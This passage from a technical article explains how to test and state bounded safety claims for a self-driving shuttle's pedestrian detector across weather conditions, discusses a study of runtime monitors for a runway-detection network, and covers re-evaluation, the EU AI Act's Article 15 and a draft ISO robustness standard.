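| Heavy rain by day | 41 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
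| Thin fog by day | 18 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The average drop is 1.6 points, so a limit on the average would have let the detector pass despite its result in heavy rain.

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction. The makers don't need it if they will put the shuttle into service only when all five disturbances pass, because a detector that is over the limit in any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all five. But if they plan to keep the disturbances that pass and drop the rest, they need the correction, because each test is another chance to include, by luck, a disturbance in which the detector is over the limit. The makers choose the second approach, so they use the correction, and lit streets at night fail by 0.3 points.

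They may test lit streets again with a larger set of new pairs, but they shouldn't keep adding pairs to the old test until it passes.

Luck can also make the worst condition look worse than it is. Suppose a detector misses 2% of people in each of 20 conditions, and the makers test 300 people in each. They should expect about six misses per condition, but the worst of the 20 will typically have about 11, or 3.7%. They should retest that condition with new people before they spend months on the apparent weakness.

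### A claim with stated limits

The five disturbances and dense fog are only a small part of the operating domain. Leaving aside distance and clothing, the shuttle's parameters allow 144 combinations of light, precipitation, fog and lens dirt. The makers should sort these by the kind of evidence they have, because a single score for all of them would give processed results the same standing as real ones:

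| Evidence | Combinations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, limit met | 5 | Dry, clear daylight (the baseline), thin fog by day |
| Real data, limit not met | 3 | Heavy rain by day, dense fog by day, lit night |
| Processed data only | 3 | Dirty lens in dry daylight (two levels), light rain at dusk |
| Untested | 133 | Rain at night, any weather on an unlit road |

The untested group is by far the largest, but its size is not a measure of risk. The five combinations in the top row may account for most of the shuttle's operating hours. The makers can now write their claim:

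> In dry, clear daylight, version 3.2 of the detector, running on the shuttle's own camera and computer, misses 1.4% of pedestrians (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 1.7%). It finds at most three percentage points fewer pedestrians at dusk or dawn in dry weather, in daytime rain of up to 10 mm per hour, or in daytime fog with visibility of 200 to 1,000 m. We have 95% confidence that the three-point limit holds in every one of these conditions. The claim applies to a clean lens, to pedestrians up to 40 m away, and to the mixture of distances and clothing on the town's route. It rests on 1,000 real pairs for each disturbance, with light and moderate rain sharing 1,000, recorded between October and April on streets that do not appear in the training data. We make no claim about night driving, heavy rain or dense fog, where the detector has not met the limit or we have not tested it, or about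 a dirty lens or light rain at dusk, which we have tested only with processed images. The shuttle does not drive itself in any conditions outside this claim. The claim ends if we change the detector, camera or computer.

The makers also need to report false alarms, with a separate limit. The claim concerns only the detector. The shuttle's safety also depends on its brakes, its speed and what it does when the detector misses somebody.

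In templates for safety arguments written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain that such detail is necessary because a claim that a system is "adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. They break it into smaller claims until each can be checked, and they look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a month of recordings in which the shuttle misses 6% of pedestrians at dusk. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim lacks enough support, such as finding that hardly any of the daylight pairs show the sun shining into the camera. The makers would then have to film in low sun or exclude it from the claim.

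### Monitoring departures from the tested domain

The claim is useful only if the shuttle can detect when it no longer applies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

An operating-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and orientation to check whether it was in the conditions the network was designed for, such as being within three nautical miles of the runway and banked by no more than ten degrees. The intended domain also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the dataset had no weather information. An out-of-distribution monitor looked for images unlike the training data. It measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, the variety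 of pixel values), and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. A model-scope monitor looked for signs of network error by comparing values inside the network with those it had produced for correct detections.

On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, the network made an error on 20.2%. All shares in the table are of the full set of images:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
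|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so. They let through errors on 10.5% of all images, which is not much better than the figure of about 12% expected from rejecting the same number at random. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance on its own, since 38% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 22% and 21% for the other two.

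The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on images altered with ImageNet-C corruptions. In the strongest fog, the network got 29.3% of all images wrong, and the monitor let through errors on only 1.2% of all images. But it also rejected about 94% of the images the network got right. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed most errors: the network got 38.6% of all images wrong, and the monitor let through errors on 32.7% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

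The shuttle's makers can avoid part of this problem because they don't have to infer the weather from the image. A rain gauge, a light meter and a visibility sensor can show directly whether the shuttle is within the tested conditions, as long as the makers allow for sensor errors. If the visibility sensor can read up to 25% too high, the shuttle should stop when it shows 250 m, so that the true visibility is never below 200 m. This monitor will stop the shuttle in many situations that the detector would have handled well, because it enforces the limits of the claim rather than predicting individual errors. It will also miss any condition that the makers never listed, so they have good reason to run an out-of-distribution monitor as well and inspect the images it flags.

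### Repeating the evaluation

Sensors can't show whether the detector still performs as well as it did in the test. ISO's draft therefore requires developers to collect representative data from actual use at regular intervals and apply the original thresholds to them. They should do this more often when the risk is higher. For the shuttle, people could label a random sample of the recordings, and a larger model, which can process the whole video afterwards, could label all of them. Developers would then use the sample to correct for the larger model's errors, with the same formula that corrected the artificial-fog results.

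A change to the equipment can matter as much as a change to the model. Developers often store a network's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on a small computer, and the draft recommends checking that this doesn't make the model cross a threshold. The shuttle's makers can check this with little work by running both versions on the same stored images. A new camera takes more work because it would record different images, so the makers would need new pairs.

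If developers retrain the detector, they have to repeat the original evaluation, because two versions with equal scores in dry weather can perform very differently in fog. They can use the old test images to check for obvious deterioration. But once they have used those images to choose between versions, the chosen version's score on them will be too high, and they need new images to support the claim. For a model that keeps learning in use, the draft requires tests on both new and earlier data, since a detector that adapts to winter may get worse in summer.

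### Legal requirements and the draft standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness with backup systems or plans for failing safely, such as stopping the shuttle in snow. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Article lets providers decide how large a performance drop is acceptable, although the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

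Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and the later date to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The Commission must instead take that article's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, so the shuttle's makers would mainly have to satisfy those rules.

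ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 is still a draft. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it at stage 40.60, which means that voting on the draft had closed. Developers can already use its methods, but its requirements may change before publication, and until then nobody can claim to comply with it as an international standard.
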